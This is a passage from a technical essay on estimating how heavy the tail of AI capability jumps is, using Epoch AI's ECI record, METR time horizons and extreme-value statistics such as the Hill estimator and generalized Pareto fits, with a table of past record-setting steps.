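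A flat stretch can make a tail look heavier. If difficulty rises only a fifth as much per doubling as usual, a given gain in ability covers five times as many doublings. The average step then grows from 0.7 doublings to 3.5, and the tail index for the ratio falls from 2.1 to 0.4 for as long as the flat stretch lasts.

METR's published figures mostly avoid this distortion, apparently by accident. Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI's ability directly, as a number, a. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these estimates, they almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line method seems to have produced a good scale of ability, even where it gave the wrong number of minutes. Its published doublings are therefore more suitable for studying jumps than the uneven curve would suggest.

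Nobody knows whether this will hold for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily beyond the 30 hours that METR's tasks covered. If difficulty levels off again over some range of longer tasks, a modest improvement could extend a model's horizon from days to weeks.

The method of analysis can also change a model's measured horizon by a sizeable part of a jump. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent, which is about a third of a doubling, or nearly half of an average step in the earlier example. In a separate note on limitations, METR (2026) explains that its two-parameter curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can therefore end up with a shorter horizon at 80 percent success.

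The level of reliability matters even more for headroom. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that METR's horizons at 80 percent success were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. METR's researchers disputed this, and a statistician who works with METR used a similar model and obtained horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss says the effect shifts the level of the whole trend, so it would affect headroom more than jumps, as a systematic error in the human task times would.

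### Does capability have a vertical axis?

Tests can rank AI models, but arguably no scale measures how much better one model is than another. A degree of temperature has a fixed meaning because physics connects it to energy and heat. No comparable theory exists for AI capability, so researchers have to choose what counts as an equal step.

For example, the time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that gain is larger than all the AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is only about 1.3 doublings. Doublings seem the more sensible measure, but that is an intuition about capability that no test result confirms. The time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the exponential growth of time horizons reflects human working speed as much as AI progress.

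The choice of tests can also distort the scale. If benchmark designers add many reasoning problems just as developers start building models that specialise in reasoning, an index may rise faster than it would with a broader set of tests.

If only the order of models is meaningful, the weight of the tail depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For any continuous distribution of the next model's capability, we can transform the scale without reordering the models so that the jump from the current model follows an exponential distribution or a power law with any index.

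A safety decision doesn't require a true scale of capability. A developer needs to know how likely the next model is to cross a threshold, and stretching the scale doesn't change that probability. To estimate expected harm, the developer can measure the harm in units such as deaths or financial losses, whether or not equal losses reflect equal gains in capability.

This reply establishes what the developer should estimate but not how to estimate it. Suppose four successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the threshold is 14 hours. A forecaster who expects the next model to double the horizon again predicts 16 hours, above the threshold. Another, who expects the next gain to match the largest past gain in hours, predicts 12, below it. The forecasters agree on the order of all the models, but forecasting from past jumps also requires assuming that jumps at different levels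 are comparable, and they compare those jumps on different scales.

### Which scale should a tester use?

To estimate the tail, a tester should choose a scale on which early and late jumps have a similar typical size. Time horizons measured in minutes or hours are unsuitable when progress is exponential, because later jumps are larger. If a one-minute horizon doubles ten times, the last doubling accounts for about half of the total gain in minutes, and the list of gains looks heavy-tailed even though every step was one doubling. Doublings and ECI points are better candidates, and the tester can check whether jumps on these scales grow or shrink as capability rises.

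The threshold should stay in the units that matter for harm, and the tester can then convert the headroom into doublings of task length. Suppose stronger safeguards are due when a model can complete the 20-step task half the time. A model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps completes it 12 percent of the time, which leaves 38 percentage points of headroom. To reach the threshold, its success per step has to rise to only 96.6 percent. The length of task it completes half the time would then grow from 6.6 steps to 20, which is 1.6 doublings. If jumps in doublings are exponential with a mean of 0.7, the next record-setting model has about a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

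The conversion is exact here because the example assumes independent steps with a constant error rate. For a real threshold, the tester would have to use data from a few models to estimate how the general scale relates to the dangerous ability, and add the uncertainty in that estimate to the tail.

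## Estimating a tail from a few dozen models

If a tester has a scale on which early and late jumps are comparable, they can use past jumps to estimate the chance of a very large one. The sample is small. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, 18 models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 hold or raise the overall ECI record, which gives 17 steps averaging 2.1 points. Statisticians have good methods for estimating tails, but developed them for subjects such as rainfall and insurance losses, where thousands of observations are common.

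Two invented distributions show what these methods can and can't do with so few steps. Both have an average step of two ECI points. In the exponential example, the chance of a step larger than x is e^(−x/2). In the power-law example, no step is smaller than one point and the tail index is 2, so the chance of a step larger than x is 1/x².

### Exponential, lognormal and power-law tails

Formally, the size of a step, X, has a heavy tail if, for every positive number λ,

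e^(λx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

When λ is tiny, e^(λx) grows very slowly. If the product still grows without limit for every positive λ, however small, the probability must fall more slowly than any exponential. In the exponential example, the product is e^((λ − ½)x), which shrinks to zero whenever λ is below one half, so the tail is not heavy. In the power-law example, the product is e^(λx)/x², which eventually grows without limit for every positive λ, so the tail is heavy.

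The lognormal distribution also meets the definition, though its tail is lighter than any power law's. The table also includes a lognormal with the same two-point average and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale.

| Chance of a step larger than | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 37% | 31% | 25% |
| 5 points | 8.2% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| 10 points | 0.67% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
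| 20 points | 0.0045% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 100 points | almost 0 | 0.0005% | 0.01% |

A step of more than 20 points is 55 times as likely under the power law as under the exponential, but a step of more than 5 points is only half as likely. The exponential gives the higher chance of exceeding any cut-off between 1.4 and 8.6 points, the range where most of the larger steps in a short record would fall. A tester therefore can't expect to detect a heavy tail by seeing many fairly large steps.

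The absence of very large steps is hardly more informative. In a record of 17 steps, the chance that none exceeds ten points is 89 percent under the exponential and 84 percent under the power law. The lognormal and the power law are even harder to distinguish, because they give the same chance of a 20-point step and differ clearly only for much larger steps.

### The mean-excess plot

Suppose a tester knows only that a step was larger than five points. Under the exponential, the step will exceed five points by an average of two, and this average excess is the same for any other cut-off. Under the power law, the average excess grows with the cut-off, from five points for steps known to exceed five to ten points for steps known to exceed ten.

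The mean-excess plot uses this difference. For each cut-off u, the tester takes the steps above u and averages the amounts by which they exceed it:

M(u) = average of (X − u) over all steps with X > u

Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, prove that as the sample grows, the plot at high cut-offs approaches a rising straight line for a power-law tail with a finite mean, a flat line for an exponential tail, and a falling line for a typical distribution with a maximum.

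Suppose ten invented steps measure 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.9, 3.9 and 5.9 points. These are the rounded average sizes of the smallest step, the second smallest and so on in sets of ten from the exponential example, so they are about as typical of it as ten numbers can be. Four of them exceed two points, by 0.2, 0.9, 1.9 and 3.9, which gives a mean excess of 1.7. The mean excess is 2.0 at a cut-off of zero, 2.0 at one point and 1.9 at three, so the plot is nearly flat, as expected for an exponential distribution.

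If the largest step were 10 points instead of 5.9, the mean excess at cut-offs of zero, one, two and three points would be 2.4, 2.7, 2.8 and 4.0. This rise suggests a heavy tail, but the exponential example also produces a step of ten points or more in about one of every 15 sets of ten steps. The right-hand end of the plot, where a heavy tail should be visible, depends on one or two observations.

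The plot also fails for the heaviest tails. If the tail index is below 1, the true mean excess is infinite at every cut-off, but the average of any sample is finite. Ghosh and Resnick prove that the plot then approaches a random curve instead of a fixed line as the sample grows. To use the plot, the tester therefore has to know in advance that the mean is finite.

### Fitting the exceedances

A more formal approach is to choose a high cut-off, discard everything below it and fit a curve to the exceedances. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, set out the theory. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which observations exceed a high enough cut-off u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

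P(X − u > x | X > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential. If ξ is negative, no step can exceed the cut-off by more than σ/|ξ|. The exponential example has a shape of 0 and a scale of 2 at any cut-off, while the power-law example has a shape of 0.5 and a scale of half the cut-off.

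A tester does not need to decide beforehand whether the tail is heavy, because the same formula covers all three cases. The usual way to fit the formula is maximum likelihood, which picks the shape and scale that make the observed exceedances most probable.

A heavy-tailed distribution can also have a shape of zero in the limit, as the lognormal does. But the lognormal approaches that limit so slowly that a fit would give a different shape at any cut-off a tester could use. For the lognormal in the table, a fit just above five points would give a shape of about 0.3, the same as a power law with an index of a little over 3. That fit could still give reasonable estimates for a ten-point step, but it would overstate the chance of a hundred-point one.

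The tester also has to choose a cut-off high enough to exclude ordinary steps, which have nothing to do with the tail, but low enough to leave enough exceedances to fit. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing it and illustrate them with 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padova, Italy. The estimated shape ranges from 0.06 to 0.29 depending on the method, equivalent to tail indices of about 17 and 3.4. There were nearly two hundred times as many rainfall observations as there are ECI steps, but they were not enough to determine how heavy the tail of rainfall is.

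In the same data, the maximum likelihood estimates of the shape varied with the cut-off, but the estimated size of a once-in-a-century rainfall stayed almost constant. This is somewhat reassuring, because a tester needs the chance of crossing a particular threshold more than the shape itself. But 139 summers of rain are a far better basis for estimating a once-in-a-century event than 17 steps are for estimating a one-in-400 step.

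### The Hill estimator

If a tester is willing to assume a power-law tail, a simpler estimate of the index is available. Bruce Hill, a statistician, introduced it in 1975. The tester takes the k largest steps, divides each by the next largest step below them, and averages the logarithms:

1/index = (1/k) · [ln(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + ln(x₂/xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ/xₖ₊₁)]

Here x₁ is the largest step, x₂ the second largest, and so on. In the original list of ten, the four largest steps are 5.9, 3.9, 2.9 and 2.2, and the fifth largest is 1.7. Dividing each of the four by the fifth gives ratios of 3.47, 2.29, 1.71 and 1.29. Their logarithms are 1.24, 0.83, 0.53 and 0.26, which average 0.72, so the estimated index is 1/0.72, or 1.4.

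An index of 1.4 would mean infinite variance and a heavier tail than in the power-law example. But the list is an idealized sample from an exponential distribution. The Hill estimator finds the best-fitting power law for the data, and its result doesn't show whether any power law fits them well.

A tester can check the estimate by repeating the calculation with different values of k. If the steps follow a power law, the estimate should settle around one value. For this list, it falls from 2.0 with the two largest steps to 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 as k rises to six. But with so few steps, chance could easily produce a drift of this size, and Belzile and Davison call finding a range of k with stable estimates notoriously difficult even in large samples.

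The estimate also changes if the tester adds a constant to every step, because it depends on ratios. Adding one point to each of the ten steps raises the index from 1.4 to 1.9. Subtracting the expected progress from each jump shifts the numbers in the same way, so the choice between raw jumps and residuals affects the estimate.

*Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) recounts Mason's 1982 proof that Hill's estimate converges on the true index if k grows without limit while its share of the sample shrinks to zero. A sample of 17 is too small to approximate these conditions, because no k is both large and a small share of 17.

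The sample size needed depends on how far from the centre the distribution starts to behave like a power law. In simulations reported in *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012), the Hill estimator needed about a million observations to recover the index of stable distributions, whose power-law tail begins far from the centre. Smaller samples could give strongly misleading estimates. Stable distributions are an unusually hard case, but nobody knows where a power-law tail in capability jumps would begin, if there is one.

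### Choosing the cut-off and comparing rivals

The best-known remedy for these problems comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Many researchers had been plotting histograms on logarithmic axes and calling any straight line a power law. In one of the paper's tests, with 10,000 artificial observations and a true index of 1.5, drawing a line through such a histogram gave an index of about 0.4. (The paper uses an exponent equal to the tail index plus one, so its own figures are 2.5 and 1.4.)

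Their procedure begins by choosing the cut-off. For each candidate, the researcher estimates the index with a formula equivalent to Hill's, then finds the largest gap between the share of observations below any value and the share that the fitted power law predicts. The candidate for which this gap is smallest becomes the cut-off.

The researcher then tests whether the power law is plausible by generating artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fitting each one the same way, and counting how many fit worse than the real data. If 10 percent or fewer fit worse, the researcher rejects the power law. About 2,500 artificial data sets make that percentage accurate to roughly one percentage point.

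Finally, the researcher compares the power law with rivals such as the exponential and the lognormal. For each rival, the log-likelihood ratio is

R = ln(probability of the data under the power law / probability of the data under the rival)

A positive R favours the power law and a negative R favours the rival. Because R varies from sample to sample, a further test checks whether it is far enough from zero to be statistically significant. If it isn't, the data are insufficient to choose between the two.

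This last comparison is essential for capability jumps because a small sample nearly always passes the plausibility test. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential. With 100 or fewer observations, the test on average did not reject the power law for any of the three. They recommend about 50 observations for estimating the index. They needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to locate the cut-off well in a deliberately hard test.

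More data don't always show which distribution fits the tail. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns*, a study of financial returns, compares the power law with the stretched exponential, in which the chance of exceeding x is e^(−(x/d)^c). When c is below 1, this tail is heavy but lighter than any power law. With suitable c and d, it can match a power law arbitrarily closely over any limited range. Standard estimators generally could not distinguish the two, even though financial researchers have far more observations than AI testers do.

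Clauset and colleagues point out that curves that agree over the data can differ enormously beyond it. If two curves fit equally well, a tester can use either one for steps of the sizes already on record. But the choice matters for a developer's margin, which is meant for steps larger than any the developer has seen.

### How many exceedances are enough?

For the Hill estimator, the standard error of the index is roughly the index divided by √k. With ten exceedances and an estimated index of 2, the 95 percent interval is

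2 ± 1.96 × 2/√10 = 2 ± 1.24

or about 0.8 to 3.2. At the lower end, the average step is infinite. At the upper end, both the mean and the variance are finite. Given a step above the cut-off, the chance that it is at least five times the cut-off would be 28 percent with an index of 0.8 and 0.6 percent with an index of 3.2.

The interval itself is uncertain, because the formula assumes a large sample. A tester could equally apply the approximation to 1/index and convert the result, which gives an interval from 1.2 to 5.3 and seems to rule out an infinite mean. *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution* (2019) reports simulations in which this conventional interval contained the true value far too rarely when k was small. If the tail is exactly a power law, an exact calculation gives 0.96 to 3.4, which still barely allows an infinite mean.

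The generalized Pareto fit is even less precise than Hill's estimate, because it also allows for a shape of zero or below. According to Belzile and Davison, its shape estimate has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for Hill's, where ξ is the true shape and n is the number of exceedances. The generalized Pareto standard error is therefore about 1/√n if the true shape is 0 and 1.5/√n if it is 0.5.

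Suppose the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of rejecting a true shape of 0 and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a true shape of 0.5. The number of exceedances must then satisfy

1.96/√n + 0.84 × 1.5/√n ≤ 0.5

An 80 percent chance of detecting a shape parameter of 0.5 requires 42 exceedances, meaning steps larger than the threshold that defines the tail. Epoch AI's data contain only 17 steps, and eight of them exceed a threshold of two points. Eight exceedances give a 36 percent chance of detection, and counting all 17 steps as part of the tail would raise it to 53 percent. Both percentages are probably optimistic, since maximum-likelihood estimates can be badly biased in small samples. Belzile and Davison suggest not fitting fewer than about 20 exceedances at all.

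The ECI record rose by more than two points about four times a year between the release of o1-mini in September 2024 and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At that rate, a tester would have to wait more than eight years for the other 34 exceedances, and the old steps would still be relevant only if the methods for building AI stayed similar enough during that time.

A tester would need fewer exceedances if they knew that one of the two running examples was exactly right and only had to find out which. Above a cut-off of two points, both examples have a mean excess of two, so the tester would have to distinguish them by how the excesses are distributed. If the power law is true, each exceedance multiplies the odds in its favour by a typical factor of 1.21, and 16 exceedances would usually produce odds of 20 to 1. If the exponential is true, the factor is only 1.10, and the tester needs about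 31. In this artificial case, a single step below one point would rule out the power law, because that example allows no steps that small, but real candidate distributions could have any shape below the cut-off.

### What distorts the fit

These calculations assume that the steps are exact, independent and complete, and that they all come from one distribution. None of these assumptions holds for ECI steps.

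Measurement error is the most visible problem. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a 90 percent interval from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If the two errors were independent, the error in the 0.8-point step between the models would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, more than the average step. It may be smaller, since models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their error. But steps can change a lot when the data are revised. GPT-5's gain over o3-pro doubled from 1.25 points in Epoch AI's earlier data to 2.49 points in the later set, though neither model had changed.

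Measurement errors can make the tail look longer or shorter than it is. Ordinary noise obscures the true pattern of the steps, while a badly measured model can create a false outlier. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which did not set a record, runs from 140.5 to 157.8, and a model measured that imprecisely could set one by luck. Some errors are also systematic. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models.

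The effect of errors on the Hill estimator depends on their size relative to the cut-off. *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation* (2023) proves that if no observation is wrong by more than E, then each ranked value (the largest, the second largest and so on) is also wrong by at most E. An error of 2.7 millimetres would hardly affect a fit to rainfall above 50 millimetres, but an error of 2.7 points is larger than the two-point cut-off that a tester of AI models might use.

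Neighbouring steps are also dependent. If a record-setting model's score is one point too high, the step up to it is one point too large and the next step is one point too small. Real advances can be dependent too. The two largest ECI steps since GPT-4 are consecutive and belong to o1-mini and o1, both early reasoning models from OpenAI, so they may be two observations of a single breakthrough. When a storm produced a cluster of extreme readings, hydrologists used to keep only the highest. If ten exceedances carried only as much information as five independent ones, the interval around an index of 2 would widen from 0.8–3.2 to 0.2–3.8.

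Unreleased models affect the estimate more subtly, because one public step may combine several internal ones. If internal steps are exponential with a mean of two points, and each internal record has an independent one-in-three chance of release, public steps are also exponential but have a mean of six points. A developer that used public data to estimate its own next internal step would therefore expect too large a jump, but a government that sees only released models would be estimating the right quantity, the size of the next public step.

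Epoch AI's rule for including models could also remove the most extreme jumps from the data. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. A model that scored above 90 percent on nearly every benchmark would have no ECI score until someone tested it on harder ones. By then, developers might have released models with intermediate scores, and the data would show several moderate jumps instead of one enormous one.

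### When the pace changes

A change in the pace of progress can make light-tailed steps look heavy-tailed. Epoch AI currently estimates that the record rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. Suppose that steps were exponential, with a mean of one point in a slow period and three points in a fast period, and a tester pooled equal numbers from both. The overall average would be two points, as in the running examples.

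The mean excess of the pooled steps rises from 2.0 at a cut-off of zero to 2.3 at one point, 2.6 at two and 2.8 at three, because a higher cut-off leaves a larger share of steps from the fast period. Beyond about five points the mean excess levels off near three, but a short record would have hardly any steps that large. The pooled distribution gives a 1.8 percent chance of a step above ten points, compared with 0.67 percent for a single exponential with the same average.

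One remedy is to fit each period separately, but this makes the sample even smaller. Whether a tester should do so depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For the next model in the current period, the recent steps are the relevant ones, and in this example they give a 3.6 percent chance of a ten-point step, twice the pooled figure. Over several years, the pace could change again, and the apparent heavy tail would then reflect a real risk. If the pace varied between many periods so that the exponential rate followed a gamma distribution, the pooled steps would follow a true power law even though the steps within every period were exponential.

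### How uncertainty fattens the forecast

The same mathematics applies when there is only one period but the tester doesn't know its average. Suppose n exponential steps have a sum S. The obvious forecast treats the observed average, S/n, as the true average, so the probability of a step above h is e^(−nh/S). This doesn't account for the possibility that the true average is larger and the observed steps happened to be small.

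To allow for it, the tester weighs every possible average by how well it explains the data. Write the rate, which is one divided by the average, as r. The probability of the observed steps is proportional to rⁿ · e^(−rS). With the standard prior for an unknown scale, which is proportional to 1/r, the rate follows a gamma distribution with parameters n and S. Averaging the chance of a large step, e^(−rh), over that distribution gives

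P(next step > h) = (S / (S + h))ⁿ

This is a power law with tail index n or, in the terms used earlier, a generalized Pareto distribution with shape 1/n. The forecast has a heavy tail even though the tester assumes the steps do not. With more data, the index rises and the formula approaches the ordinary exponential.

| Steps observed, averaging 2 points | Chance of a step above 10 points | Chance of a step above 20 points |
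|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.41% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.098% |
| 17 | 1.2% | 0.038% |
| 50 | 0.85% | 0.011% |
| Average known exactly | 0.67% | 0.0045% |

When the average is estimated from 17 steps, uncertainty about it nearly doubles the chance of a ten-point step and makes a 20-point step more than eight times as likely. With five steps, a 20-point step is more likely than in the power-law example.

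For exponential steps, the formula also holds exactly without a prior. Whatever the true average step, the next step exceeds c times the sum of the previous n steps with probability (1 + c)^(−n). If a tester repeatedly set margins this way, the margins would therefore fail at the stated rate in the long run.

Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty in its own forecasts in a similar way. It refits the trend to 500 versions of the index and adds the scatter of models around each fitted line, using Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve when there are few data points. For January 1, 2027, the reasoning trend gives an ECI score of about 170 for a new record-setting model, with a 90 percent interval from 166.2 to 176.4. The upper limit is 6.4 points above the central forecast, or about three average steps.

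The predictive formula still depends on steps being exponentially distributed, which 17 steps are too few to establish. A tester who gives 90 percent weight to the exponential example and 10 percent to the power law should put the chance of a 20-point step at about 0.029 percent, or one in 3,400. That is six times the chance under the exponential alone, and 86 percent of it comes from the power law. For steps that large, the forecast depends mainly on the weight given to the power law, and the available record can barely change that weight.

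## What the general capability records show

The record ECI score has risen at two different speeds since late 2021. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that held the record at some point before the end of 2025. In the best fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 8, 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that.

Two lines nearly always fit better than one because they allow the slope to change, so Epoch AI compared the fits on AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra flexibility. AIC favoured two lines by 13.5 to 1, and BIC by 5.7 to 1. In 2,000 random resamplings of the frontier data, AIC favoured two lines 90 percent of the time and BIC about 80 percent. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

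Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But the 90 percent interval for the date of the bend ends on August 19, 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models in the data, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12. The method itself may explain the mismatch. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden rise in level. If a jump and a faster pace arrive together, the steeper line, extended backwards, meets the old one before the jump happened:

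lead time = size of jump / (new pace − old pace)

With the two fitted paces, a jump of three points in September 2024 would put the bend about five months too early, in April.

Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up, of 1.95 times, starting in the same month. They also tested how quickly their method could detect an acceleration, using artificial data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months. But the method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the artificial histories that had none, and in up to 54 percent under the worst conditions. It counted a speed-up as an acceleration only if the pace at least doubled, so the 1.95-times change in the real data fell just below the threshold.

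### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's first study compared a bent line only with a straight one. Its April 2026 study compared eight curves, in which y is the capability score and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A one-off jump and a new constant pace |
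| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Ever faster acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

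The power law in this table describes growth over time and has nothing to do with power-law tails.

Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. It tested the curves on predictions to avoid rewarding those that fit past data well but predict poorly. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on all later data, then added one more observation to the early set and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI then dropped observations to see whether the winner changed, and counted every curve that beat the original winner in at least 5 percent of these trials as one of the best.

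On the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the older trend predicted, and their trend was about two to three times as steep. The result held across four ways of preparing the data, one of which filled in daily values between records to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

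Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the study establishes an acceleration but not its form. Forecasts of future jumps depend on that form. Under the reasoning split, the pace is constant again and future steps should resemble recent ones, whereas under the exponential or hyperbolic curve, steps grow even if developers keep releasing models at the same intervals. The split also depends on knowing that reasoning models form a separate group, and nobody could have drawn a trend line for them in mid-2024, before any of them was public.

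WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a moderate change of pace.

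The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### Time horizons up to November 2026

Estimates of the time horizon's doubling time have shortened. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, estimated about seven months since 2019 and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

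Greenblatt had seen good arguments for much faster progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but "didn't involve any very large jumps". This is useful evidence against a heavy tail because he had identified the expansion of reinforcement learning in advance as a plausible cause of a large jump, and no such jump followed when it happened.

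The 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and the 27 hours that the best public models reached in November 2026 can't be used to calculate a jump, because METR had changed the tasks and the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain. Opus 4.6 came out about nine and a half months earlier, long enough for 2.6 doublings at the current rate, which would give roughly 73 hours. In March, Cotra had guessed that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. Given the problems with the measurements, the lower figure of 27 hours doesn't show that progress slowed.

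Models did worse on the new tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's warning about abilities that are hard to check.

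The doubling time changed only slightly, by less than 10 percent, when ErnestScribbler varied the method. Allowing for uncertainty in human task times, which METR treats as exact, widened the confidence intervals of individual horizons by 14 percent. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

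Repeating each task more often would do little to make the estimate of a model's horizon more precise, because a model that has solved a task once will usually solve it again. Better precision requires more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of attempts by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83 percent.

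### A further acceleration at Anthropic

Progress may have accelerated again since the acceleration of 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis, and other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR pooled models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times.

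Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause but thought AI had probably driven much of the gain.

Public scores up to June 2026 show no acceleration of that size. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. That is a pace of 15 points a year, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the period since April 2024. If the public frontier had started improving 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, the top score in June would have been about 172. At 1.4 times as fast, it would have been about 167, just above the top of Fable 5's interval (165.8).

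Both findings could be correct. METR's assessment extends four months further, the AECI includes benchmarks that the public index lacks, and Anthropic could have improved faster by catching up with competitors in some areas without moving the overall frontier as much. The pooled estimate is more relevant for forecasting the next public record, but a forecast of Anthropic's next model should give more weight to the higher figure.

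### The steps in the ECI record

These studies all fit trends, but a well-established trend can still leave the distribution of steps around it unclear. The table lists the steps in Epoch AI's data, starting from DeepMind's Gopher, which scored 104.0 in December 2021. The last column shows each step minus the progress expected since the previous record, at 8.3 points a year before April 8, 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it.

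| New record | Released | Days since last record | Step in ECI points | Step minus expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | Dec 2021 | 5 | 5.0 | +4.9 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Jan 2022 | 46 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 46 | 8.7 | +7.6 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 364 | 7.2 | −1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 352 | 0.8 | −7.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 40 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 34 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
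| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 11 | 4.0 | +3.5 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 111 | 4.1 | −0.6 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 96 | 5.9 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apr 2025 | 113 | 1.8 | −3.0 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 7 | 2.7 | +2.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 55 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 58 | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 61 | 0.3 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 42 | 3.7 | +1.9 |

The 16 steps average 3.1 points. The first four average 5.4 points and the other twelve average 2.3. Steps became smaller as progress became faster because new records now arrive about every two months. GPT-4's step of 7.2 points was large but slightly less than a year of ordinary progress.

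GPT-3.5 is the largest surprise, at 7.6 points above expectation, or about 11 months of progress at the pace of the time. This estimate is also one of the least reliable. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and the interval for its predecessor, Megatron-Turing NLG, runs from 94 to 127, so the true step could have been zero. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023.

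The largest surprise since April 2024 has been Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 3.5 points above expectation, equivalent to less than three months of progress. The ten residuals from GPT-4o onwards have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Errors of about two points in each score could alone produce a standard deviation of up to 2.8, so recent models probably did not truly depart from the trend by more than a few points.

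### An illustrative tail fit

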